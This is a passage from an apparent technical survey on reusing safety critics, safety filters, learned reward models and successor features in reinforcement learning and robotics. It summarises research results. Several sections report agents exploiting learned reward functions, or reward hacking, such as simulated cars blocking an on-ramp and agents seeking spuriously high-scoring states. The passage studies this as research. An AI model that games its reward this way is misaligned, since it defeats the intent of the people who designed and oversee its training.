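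Srinivasan and colleagues tested the critic on three simulated problems. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way around. Its fall rate during training was 1%. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practiced walking at 0.3 m/s learned to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time during training, and a robot trained with the same algorithm but no critic fell about three times as often. In the third, a five-fingered hand that had practiced quarter turns of a cube had to turn it an eighth of a turn further. The hand dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any competing method, but an agent trained without a critic became better at the task.

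The critic still depends on a policy, because the next action $a'$ in the formula comes from $\pi$. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so even a cautious action often precedes a fall, and a critic trained on all of the agent's experience would assign a high risk to that action. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic mostly on recent runs in which it was already blocking the riskiest actions.

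At the ledge from the first section, a critic trained on policy A estimates the risk of staying one more step at $0.02 + 0.98 \times 2.2\% \approx 4.2\%$, which is below a 5% threshold, so staying is allowed. If this critic guards policy B, it allows B to stay on every step, and B falls 16.9% of the time, the same as without a guard. The 4.2% estimate holds only if the robot will probably leave on the next step, as A would but B would not.

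The paper's safety proof excludes this case because it assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, and the 2% slip is below it. The proof also assumes that the practice data cover every state and action the agent will meet on the new task.

The discount factor also limits how far ahead the critic can warn of failure. Srinivasan and colleagues set it to 0.7 for the robot and the hand, so a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps counts as only $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$. This is below the 0.1 threshold, so the action is allowed. Such a short warning may be enough for a robot losing its balance, but a fast car would need more.

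### Taking the task policy out of the definition

Control theorists avoid this dependence with the value function from the first section, $V(s) = \max_\pi \min_t l(s_t)$, which assumes the safest possible policy. The margin $l$ is negative inside the failure set, and its worst value over a whole run is the smaller of two numbers, the margin now and the worst margin later. The agent's action can only change the second. If $f(s,a)$ is the next state, then

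$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, l(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

This is the safety Bellman equation, the basis of a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The equation contains no reward or task policy.

It leads directly to a safety filter. Suppose that some policy proposes an action $a_{\text{task}}$. The filter executes

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V\big(f(s,a_{\text{task}})\big) \ge 0,\\[2pt] \arg\max_{a'} V\big(f(s,a')\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

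If $V(s) \ge 0$, the equation implies that at least one action leads to a state where $V$ is also at least 0. The filter executes the proposed action if it leads to such a state, and otherwise executes the best available action, which must lead to one. So $V$ never becomes negative, and because $V(s) \le l(s)$, neither does the margin. This holds for any source of proposed actions, including a person.

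Using the safest policy as the reference is not enough when harm is a matter of chance. At the ledge, staying one step and then leaving as soon as possible carries a risk of $0.02 + 0.98 \times 2.0\% \approx 4.0\%$. A guard with a 5% threshold would allow this on every step, and B would again fall 16.9% of the time, because each check leaves out the risk that the robot has already taken.

One fix is to track the remaining budget, as *Beyond Hard Constraints* does. Reachability analysis usually counts the whole strip beside the ledge as unavoidable failure instead, so the filter stops both A and B before they step onto it. This prevents falls but also keeps both robots from using the strip.

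The value function still depends on the definition of failure in $l$ and on the dynamics $f$, so the agile and sluggish cars would need separate filters. A filter also depends on the sensors, since it uses them to determine the system's current state.

### What the guarantee covers

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not make a policy worse at its task, although many engineers expect it to. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action only if the action could take the system into the unavoidable-failure set. It treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, the filter may correct it, and the agent receives the reward for the action the robot performs.

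The theorem has three parts. No failure occurs during training, whatever the agent proposes. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one. When run behind the same filter, a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment achieves as high a return as the best policy that never fails.

The third part holds because a policy that takes only safe actions behaves the same with or without the filter, which has nothing to correct. Any policy combined with the filter is also a safe policy. Training behind the filter therefore gives access to every safe way of doing the task and to no unsafe ones.

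The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every run starts outside the unavoidable-failure set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time. Oh and colleagues note that developers need to compute such a filter only once for any number of tasks, provided the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. The safety result covers every policy, but the performance result covers only policies trained with the filter in place, so it does not apply when a developer adds a filter to an existing policy.

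Perfect filters are hard to build because exact numerical methods become impractical above six continuous state variables. The simulated car that Oh and colleagues used has more than 40 observation variables, so they learned $V$ and a fallback policy by reinforcement learning and built two filters from them. One filter used only the learned $V$. It allowed some violations during training, but fewer than occurred with two standard methods that had no filter.

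The other filter simulated taking each proposed action and then following the fallback policy, and checked whether the car would reach a standstill, which is known to be safe. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The policies trained with this filter earned at least as much reward as those from the standard methods. The guarantee came from the simulated check, so a developer without an accurate simulator would have to rely on the learned $V$.

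### Learned guards on new tasks and objects

A component can also inform a policy about danger without overriding it. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a network to predict how many steps remain before the next harm, as a probability for each range of steps, and gave this prediction to the policy as an extra input. On a simulated task in which a robot must reach a goal without entering hazardous zones, the extra input raised the reward of a standard safe-learning algorithm from 6.25 to 11.63 and slightly lowered the rate of harm.

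Mani and colleagues then trained the network on a different task, pressing buttons in the right order, and moved it to the goal task. With the transferred network frozen, a new agent learned faster and met its cost limit sooner than one with no such network. But a network trained from scratch on the goal task gave better final results, which Mani and colleagues attribute to differences in where hazards appear in the two tasks. When they fine-tuned the transferred network, the agent reached the same final performance and still met the cost limit sooner.

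They describe the network as policy-agnostic because they train it on the agent's past experience under many policies. But its estimates average over those policies and so still depend on them. If the log contained as many visits to the ledge by A as by B, a network trained on it would estimate the chance of falling at about 15%. That is close to B's figure, because B stays longer and supplies most of the records.

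Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, applied the safety Bellman equation to camera images. They wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Spills are easy to see but very hard to define with a formula. They trained a world model on recordings. This is a network that predicts a compressed form of what the cameras will show after a given action. A classifier trained on labelled images supplied $l$. They then solved for $V$ entirely within the world model's predictions, which required no further spills by the real robot.

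The recordings consisted of 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 careful demonstrations and 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. The resulting filter guarded a human operator and two imitation-learned policies, without retraining between users. The weaker policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four it spilled a single piece. The stronger policy spilled one piece in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

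The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colors and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from two of three kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the vision network recognized the bags as similar, but the world model's training data didn't show how the stiffer ones move. In a separate test with a simulated car, they trained the world model on data without right turns. The filter then treated failure as unavoidable whenever only a right turn could prevent it.

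They also compared the filter with the 2020 safety critic in a simulated task where an arm must lift a block without topling its two neighbors. Both guards used the same world model and failure classifier. The critic's reference policy only minimized risk, so it did not depend on the task either. The results cover 50 runs per guard.

| Guard | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
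| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter did better than the critic without careful tuning of the threshold. But it still allowed a failure in one run out of five, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the learned $V$ all weaken the formal guarantee.

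### Constraints stated in language

A filter of this kind enforces one definition of failure, so a new definition requires a new $V$. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) instead trained a single filter that takes the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". Its inputs come from the vision and language part of $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action policy (a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements).

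In a simulated pick-and-place task, a controller that ignored the constraint collided with a forbidden object in 76% of runs. Separate filters, one per object, reduced this to 56%, and the general filter reduced it to 46%. But task success fell from 100% to 54% with the separate filters and to 40% with the general one. In a table-wiping task, the separate filters were safer, with collisions in 58% of runs, compared with 72% for the general filter and 84% without a filter. With either kind of filter, the robot wiped about 6% of the dirt, compared with 62% without one.

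Tabbara and colleagues tested whether the filter follows the constraint or avoids every object. They put two objects in a scene, named only one of them in the constraint, and steered the arm toward each in turn. They repeated the test with objects the filter had never seen in training, such as a moka pot.

| | Touched the named object | Touched the other object |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
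| Pick and place, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, new objects | 56% | 70% |

Tabbara and colleagues call this partial transfer. In the pick-and-place task, though, the difference between the two objects shrank from 48 points to 8, so the sentence had little effect on new objects. The results were better when the robot had to pick up colored blocks in a stated order. With three blocks, it followed the order in 82% of runs with new colors, about the same as with familiar ones. With four blocks, it did so in 64% of runs with familiar colors and 44% with new ones. All of these tests used familiar kinds of rule with new objects, colors or shapes, and a different kind of rule would need new training.

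The margin $l$ still came from distances measured inside the simulator. A robot in a home has no such measurements, so Tabbara and colleagues tested whether general vision-language models could identify failures from images. The best of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 56% of failures and 95% of non-failures. Several others labelled almost every image as safe. A filter can only prevent the failures that $l$ represents, so one trained on these judgments would miss many failures.

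### Filters on robot foundation models

Vision-language-action policies are good candidates for an external filter because they are expensive to train and developers use the same one for many tasks. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) added a filter to one such policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, without retraining the policy. On SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks with obstacles, the share of collision-free runs rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success also rose.

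This filter computes what counts as safe from a map of the occupied space, rather than learning it. Depth cameras supply the map, and the filter solves an equation on it to obtain a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. The filter then changes the commanded joint velocities as little as it can while preventing the function's value from falling too quickly at sample points all over the arm. When the robot grasps an object, the filter adds sample points around it, so the object also stays clear of obstacles.

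The same filter can protect any policy that controls the same arm, and its safety condition does not depend on training data. But the guarantee holds only if the cameras never underestimate the size of an obstacle and the motors follow the corrected commands closely enough. It also covers only collisions, not other accidents such as spilling a drink without hitting anything.

### Choosing the substitute action

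For harms that geometry does not capture, a filter has to predict what each action will do. It must detect that the proposed action is dangerous and then find a better one. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured these two abilities separately and found that learned models can detect dangerous actions without being able to find better ones.

A vision-language-action policy can produce different movements from the same state, so a filter can request 16 short movement sequences and pick the safest. Bolla first used an exact copy of the simulator to predict the result of each sequence. On the benchmark LIBERO-10, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 88% of its runs, but only 70.5% were free of violations such as pushing a bystander object or tilting a carried one too far. The filter raised the violation-free share to 94%, while task success fell to 83%. Safety also improved for the two other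 policies tested.

Bolla then trained critics to replace the simulator, using 46,202 decisions by one policy. A critic's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen dangerous case as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Across all decisions, the critics scored up to 0.864, but a critic that saw only the state, and not the proposed action, scored the same. When the critics had to rank the 16 candidates from a single state, they scored between 0.551 and 0.560. They had learned to recognize dangerous situations but had learned almost nothing about which action would get the robot out of them.

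The training data may be part of the reason. A critic can learn to choose only from decisions that include both safe and unsafe candidates, and there were only 1,641 of these. Choosing a safe candidate also requires more precise information than detecting danger. When Bolla gave the critic object positions with a median error of 2.35 mm instead of the exact simulator positions, the critic still detected danger well, with a score of 0.95, but the share of cases in which it chose a safe candidate fell from 100% to 61%. Random choice would have achieved 28%.

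The switching filter has the same weakness if its $V$ is learned. Its fallback is the action with the highest predicted value in the current state, so the filter must rank the actions in that state correctly. Good overall accuracy at separating safe states from unsafe ones is not evidence that it does.

On one benchmark, all 64 candidates were unsafe in 43% of the cases where the first proposal was unsafe. Bolla therefore added two fixed motions, lifting the arm and lifting it away from the nearest bystander object. With $\pi_{0.5}$, trying just these two motions whenever the first proposal looked unsafe came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full filter's safety rate on two benchmarks. The comparison still relied on the exact simulator. The full filter also took 5 to 8 seconds for each flagged decision, while each decision covers only a quarter of a second of robot action.

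A substitute can also be safe and still disrupt the task. The switching filter waits until the last moment and then takes the action that is best for safety, regardless of what the policy was trying to do. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, studied this with human drivers in a racing simulator, where sudden overrides can surprise the person at the wheel. Their filter builds on a standard condition from control theory,

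$$V\big(f(s,a)\big) \ge (1-\alpha)\,V(s),$$

which limits how much of the remaining safety margin a single step may use up. Among the actions that meet the limit, the filter picks the one closest to the driver's own. If $\alpha$ is 1, the filter intervenes only at the edge of the safe set, and smaller values make it intervene earlier and more gently. In a study with 83 drivers, this improved safety compared with no assistance. The drivers also felt more in control than with the last-moment filter, which was no safer.

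Tabbara and colleagues used a similar rule in their language-conditioned filter. The filter sampled actions from the safety policy, added small variations of the proposed action, and executed the one closest to the proposal among those the critic rated safe. Overall, this worked better than taking the safety policy's first suggestion.

### What interventions do to the guarded policy

Even a small correction changes where the robot goes next, and it may leave a policy trained by imitation in a situation its demonstrations didn't cover. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, using a real robot arm and two vision-language-action policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer, always with an obstacle on the direct path.

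Without a filter, both policies hit the obstacle in every run. With a filter there were no collisions, but $\pi_{0.5}$ rarely completed its tasks. Its success rate, counting runs with collisions, fell from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer. The filter had moved the arm off the demonstrated path, and the policy usually could not continue from there.

Huang and colleagues kept the filter the same and changed the demonstrations. All versions of each policy learned from the same number of demonstrations. In one version, the demonstrators varied their paths with no obstacle in the way, and in another, they went around obstacles on different sides. The table gives the share of 20 runs that completed the task without a collision.

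| Demonstrations | Sponge, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths, filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Detours around obstacles, filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

This fits the theorem on perfect filters, which guarantees good performance only for policies trained with the filter in place. Varied demonstrations are an easier substitute, since they include some of the states a filter might push the policy into. On SafeLIBERO, however, Wilkinson and colleagues found that task success rose without any retraining. Their filter treats each sequence of actions from the policy as a path and steers the arm back toward it after a correction, which may have kept the robot in states more familiar to the policy. The tasks and obstacles also differed,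 so the two results are not directly comparable.

The ability to cope with the filter's interventions transferred from one task to another. Huang and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 100 detour demonstrations from the sponge task and 100 direct ones from the drawer task. With the filter running, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after training on direct demonstrations alone. Policies trained on more varied data still needed the filter. On the sponge task without it, the policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in only 80% of runs, and the one trained on detours in only 65%. A developer who replaces a policy can therefore keep the filter, but should first test whether the new policy can finish its tasks with the filter running.

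## The case that a learned evaluator holds only near the policies that produced its data

A safety filter needs a definition of failure, and for many goals nobody can write one down. In those cases, developers fit a reward function to people's judgments, usually while training the agent it guides. The agent acts, people compare short clips of its behavior, developers refit the reward function to those comparisons, and the agent trains on the new version. If the agent ends up behaving well, the reward function looks ready to train other agents too.

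McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a reward function learned alongside one agent may fail to train a new one. The human comparisons it was trained on cover only what the original agent did. When that agent exploited an error in the reward function, people saw the result and marked it down, which removed the error. Errors about situations the agent never reached remain, and its good behavior is no evidence against them. The original agent also trained on a long series of reward functions, each of which only had to rank a small improvement above its current behavior. A new agent has to learn everything from the last one alone. If that fails, McKinney and colleagues say, the procedure has at most learned a policy and shouldn't be called "reward learning".

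### The relearning test

The relearning test checks a reward function on an agent that had no part in producing it:

1. Train a source agent and a reward function together, as above.
2. Freeze the reward function, so that no further comparisons can correct it.
3. Give a new agent random initial weights and train it on the frozen function alone.
4. Measure how much true reward each of the two agents collects.

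The last step requires a task whose true reward the experimenters know and can hide from the agents, such as a video game. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this test on nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. For each game, they froze the reward model from their best run and trained a new agent on it. The new agents never did significantly better than agents trained alongside their reward models, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the model scored too highly. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of this kind only when the feedback had stopped.

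That test took up half a page of the earlier paper. McKinney and colleagues made it their main subject and asked what makes the failures better or worse. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, so the failures could not have come from a labeler misunderstanding the task.

Their first task was HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that is rewarded for forward speed, with a small penalty for effort. They collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds and varied only how long the source agent trained between rounds, from 20,000 steps per round (1 million in total) to 160,000 (8 million in total). For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each frozen reward function, for a total of 50 new agents per setting.

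More training improved the source agents but made the new agents worse, so anyone who chose reward functions by how well the source agents performed would have chosen the wrong ones.

McKinney and colleagues looked for the cause in the comparisons. In an 8-million-step run, nearly all the clips showed high-reward behavior, while in a 1-million-step run they covered the full range from bad to good. They suspect that the reward function in the longer runs overfitted to good running and had little data on how bad running turns into good running. A new agent flails at first, and such a function gives the least guidance on that behavior.

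This is a hypothesis, since the paper did not test it by rebalancing the clips. The effect did not appear in a simple 10-by-10 grid world, where longer training moved the learned function further from the true one but the new agents did no worse.

If the hypothesis is right, it is a particular problem for safety components. Once a source agent has become very safe, its clips show almost only safe behavior, so a cost function learned alongside it will have little data on the unsafe states where an untrained agent begins.

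### High scores in places the agent never went

The second task used a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall into an inside room and an outside room, with a gap two cells wide between them. The agent earns reward for staying inside. Source agents mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little about the outside. The data did not constrain the network's output there to be accurate, and in some outside cells the output was very high. If one of those cells scores higher than anything inside, the best policy under the learned function is to go there and stay.

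A source agent has to come across such a cell before it can exploit it. The new agents did not have to, because the grid was small enough for McKinney and colleagues to compute the best policy directly from the learned function. With a single reward network, some new agents did far better than their source agents, and almost as many did far worse, with a return near zero.

They tried to fix this with an ensemble, which averages several networks. They trained five, each on a random resample of the comparisons, and rescaled the outputs before averaging. The networks give similar outputs where they have data. Elsewhere their spurious peaks tend to fall in different cells, so averaging flattens them. Suppose the errors in 200 cells outside the data were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error would be about 2.7 for a single network and about 1.2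 for the average of five. Real networks share some of their errors, so the true benefit is smaller, but with the ensemble every new agent still did at least as well as its source agent. The source agents' performance barely changed, so an ordinary evaluation would not have shown that the ensemble mattered.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the networks share. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found an error that comes from the training data. They trained a network on the true reward in a grid where the agent must reach a goal block and cover it. The network learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. This rule is almost perfect on the training data because a covered block is invisible. But an agent trained with this network as its reward would also head for any object that made the goal blocks disappear.

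Even so, the wrong rule did little harm in the new environment that Michaud and colleagues tried, a grid with two goal blocks. The network's outputs there were badly off, but agents trained on them earned almost the same true reward as agents trained on the true reward function. Comparing a learned reward function with the true one is therefore no substitute for training an agent on the learned one.

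### Reward functions that survived retraining

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had better results with a reward that a designer writes and a network then corrects:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{designer}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

In one task, the designer rewards self-driving cars for a high average speed on a highway, and the cars block the on-ramp so nobody can merge. The method learns $g$ from comparisons between runs of the current policy and runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It also discourages changes to the reward where the designer's version already ranked the two runs correctly.

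Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then repeated McKinney and colleagues' test with new random seeds on three tasks: highway traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. All the retrained policies were near-optimal. When the team trained policies for longer than it had while learning the correction, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as were used to learn the correction. This restricts reuse, since a developer may want a new agent precisely because it can optimize harder.

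Their setup also starts policies for these three tasks from the reference policy's weights. If the retrained policies started there too, they skipped the early flailing that McKinney and colleagues think causes trouble, which made the test easier.

The reference policy does not have to be good. A randomly initialized one worked about as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the random policy visiting states and actions that the trained policy does not.

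### A reward model that goes stale during one training run

With language models, the problem can arise even when the evaluator isn't moved to another agent. Developers usually train the reward model once, on responses from a starting model $\pi_1$, and the policy then moves away from $\pi_1$ as it trains. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited data from $\pi_1$ would not keep such a reward model accurate. If the network cannot represent human preferences exactly, training makes it most accurate on responses typical of $\pi_1$, and different parameters would be more accurate for a later policy $\pi_i$.

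Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving each one the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the current policy is three times as likely as $\pi_1$ to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. The annotator's choice cancels out, because it depends on the two responses and not on which policy wrote them. (Similar weights can estimate how a new policy would perform from old data.)

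Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model twice per run, after every 100,000 training samples. They also changed the standard penalty for moving away from $\pi_1$ to penalize distance from the policy at the last retraining. The table shows how often a larger reward model, used in place of human judges, scored the trained model's response above a reference response.

| Task and model | Standard training | With retrained reward models |
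|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. The method needs no new labels, and it increased training time for a 1-billion-parameter model by 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes.

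The weights themselves may explain little of the improvement. Raw weights for whole responses vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues capped them at 10 and raised them to the power 0.001. After that, no weight can exceed the neutral value of 1 by more than about 0.2%, and a pair that the current policy is a million times less likely to write still gets a weight of 0.986. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training scored 59.6%, changing only the penalty while keeping the original reward model scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore did not require changing the reward model, which suggests that it was less stale than the table implies. The ablations do not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the weighting.

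Reweighting also cannot supply information that the old data lack. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight is ten times larger, offsetting it takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. The method also needs the probability of every response under the model that generated it, which developers often don't have for preference data from elsewhere.

### Updating the reward model along with the policy

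*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a broader move toward training the reward model and policy together. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its reward model takes the policy's internal activations as an extra input, and the method updates a small part of that model at every training step. On a chat benchmark, this raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. When Huang and colleagues added the activations but did not train the part that processes them, the win rate fell to 24.4%, about the same as with random noise. That part has to be trained on one particular network's activations, so a developer would have to retrain it before using the reward model with a different policy.

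Constantly updating a reward model can also make it worse. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), naive updating during training drove the reward model's accuracy down toward chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Updates helped only when a scheme balanced them.

Some fixed evaluators stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, using 25,600 answers that a small model produced while training on those estimates. The gap between reward and correctness stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. These questions had an answer key, which questions about harm often lack. The training also tested the judge less than the number of answers suggests, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all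 were wrong, which gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

### Training a reward model to ignore the difference

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, keep the reward model separate and try to make it insensitive to the shift. They start with labelled comparisons from a source domain, such as English posts, and unlabelled text from a target domain, such as Korean posts. One output of the network learns to score responses from the labelled data. A second output measures how far apart the two domains lie in the network's internal representation, and training shrinks that distance. Their theorem explains why this should help:

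$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{source}} + \frac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_{\text{source}}, \mu_{\text{target}}).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which the reward model disagrees with the true preferences, and $K$ limits how quickly its score can change between similar inputs. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the source examples must move to match the target examples.

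Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the preferences came from English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese. It rose from 84.5% to 92.0% on a safety dataset with ten labelled examples. Moving from short arguments to long essays worked less well. The rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56, while a model trained on essay labels reached 0.86.

In all these cases the text changed, but no policy was training against the reward model. A developer could collect unlabelled outputs from a new agent and use the same method. But if the new agent has learned to exploit the reward model, the exploit is part of what distinguishes its outputs from the old ones, and training the network to ignore that difference could hide the exploit.

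### Poor data or a limit of principle?

Those who favor separate safety components can attribute all of these failures to poor data. The same number of HalfCheetah comparisons trained better agents when the clips covered a wider range. The grid-world failures came from a room that the data barely covered. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze reward models in several environments and kept training agents on them. The agents exploited a frozen model unless its data already captured the true reward. On this view, the solution is to vary the source of the data, as researchers proposed for constraints. For the network that rewarded the absence of goal blocks, this means varying the environment too, since more runs in the same grid would have confirmed the wrong rule.

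The opposing view is that no fixed dataset can be broad enough, because training moves a policy toward whatever behavior the evaluator still overrates. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Lukas Fluri and others that a reward model with a small training error can still produce a policy far from the best one. Ackermann and colleagues' own argument about compromise applies only to a network too limited to represent the preferences, so a better network might solve that problem.

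An experiment could distinguish these explanations by holding the number of comparisons fixed while separately varying their coverage and the size of the reward network. If the data are too narrow, replacing some of the good clips in the 8-million-step HalfCheetah runs with bad and mediocre ones should keep the new agents from failing. This should also hold under longer training and with other algorithms, a test McKinney and colleagues did not run. If the network is too small, a larger one should help where broader data do not. If new agents keep finding more errors after both changes, the limit is one of principle.

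The insulin task would be a good place to start, because its repaired reward function worked until the policy trained for too long. Researchers could collect comparisons from the deteriorated policy, repair the function again and train another new agent for longer. If the data were the problem, the failures should become rarer with each round and eventually stop.

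## Storing consequences apart from costs: successor features

Better data cannot fix every reused critic. At the ledge, the critic trained on policy A was exact for A but wrong about policy B, because it stored only the product of how long A stays there and how risky each step is. The third approach to reuse is to train critics in two parts from the start, one that predicts what a policy will bring about and one that rates how good or bad each outcome is.

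### Splitting a critic in two

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this method for agents that face a series of tasks in one environment. The designer chooses a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, which are numbers measured at each step, such as the amount of liquid a robot has just spilled. The reward for a step must be a weighted sum of these features, $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot w$. The value of a policy then splits:

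$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\cdot w\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]\cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w .$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum. The rest is $\psi^\pi$, the successor features, which give the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. A cost function splits in the same way, with its own weights $w_c$.

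The two parts call for different training. Finding $w$ is ordinary regression from measured features to observed rewards. The successor features obey the same kind of recursive equation as a critic,

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big],$$

so any method that trains a critic can train them, with one output per feature. The idea goes back to Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993, which predicts future visits to each individual state. Features make it practical when there are too many states to list.

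Barreto and colleagues point out that the weighted sum can in principle represent any reward, because a designer can include the reward itself as a feature. But the designer has to know the reward to do this. To cover a task or harm that comes up later, the features must already include the right measurements.

### New weights for old policies

Suppose a household robot has two stored policies, which would take different actions in its current state. Its three features are progress on its task, closeness to a person, and spills. The table gives each policy's successor features for the action it would take, and the resulting score under two sets of weights.

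| | Progress | Closeness | Spills | Weights (1, −0.1, −0.1) | Weights (1, −1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Policy 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Under the first set, policy 1 scores $0.9 - 0.05 - 0.01 = 0.84$ and policy 2 scores 0.69, so policy 1 is better. If the robot moves to a home with small children and its owner raises the penalties, policy 1 drops to $0.9 - 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.2$ and policy 2 is better, with 0.6. These new scores can be calculated without retraining. An ordinary critic would have stored only the totals 0.84 and 0.69, which aren't enough to calculate them.

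### Combining stored policies

The best stored policy may differ from one state to the next. Barreto and colleagues therefore let the agent choose again at every step, a rule they call generalized policy improvement. For each action, the agent computes the score of taking that action and then following each stored policy. It takes the action with the highest score under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w .$$

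Their first theorem limits how far the combined policy can fall short of the best stored one when every estimated value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth:

$$\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With exact values, the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored policy from every state. It can do better than all of them if different policies are best in different states, because each score is calculated as if the agent will stick with one policy, but the agent can switch later. Because errors add up over time, the bound is $40\epsilon$ for a discount factor of 0.95 and $200\epsilon$ for 0.99.

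The second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible policy for the new task. If the library holds optimal policies for tasks with weights $w_j$, and the new task has weights $w_i$, the loss is at most

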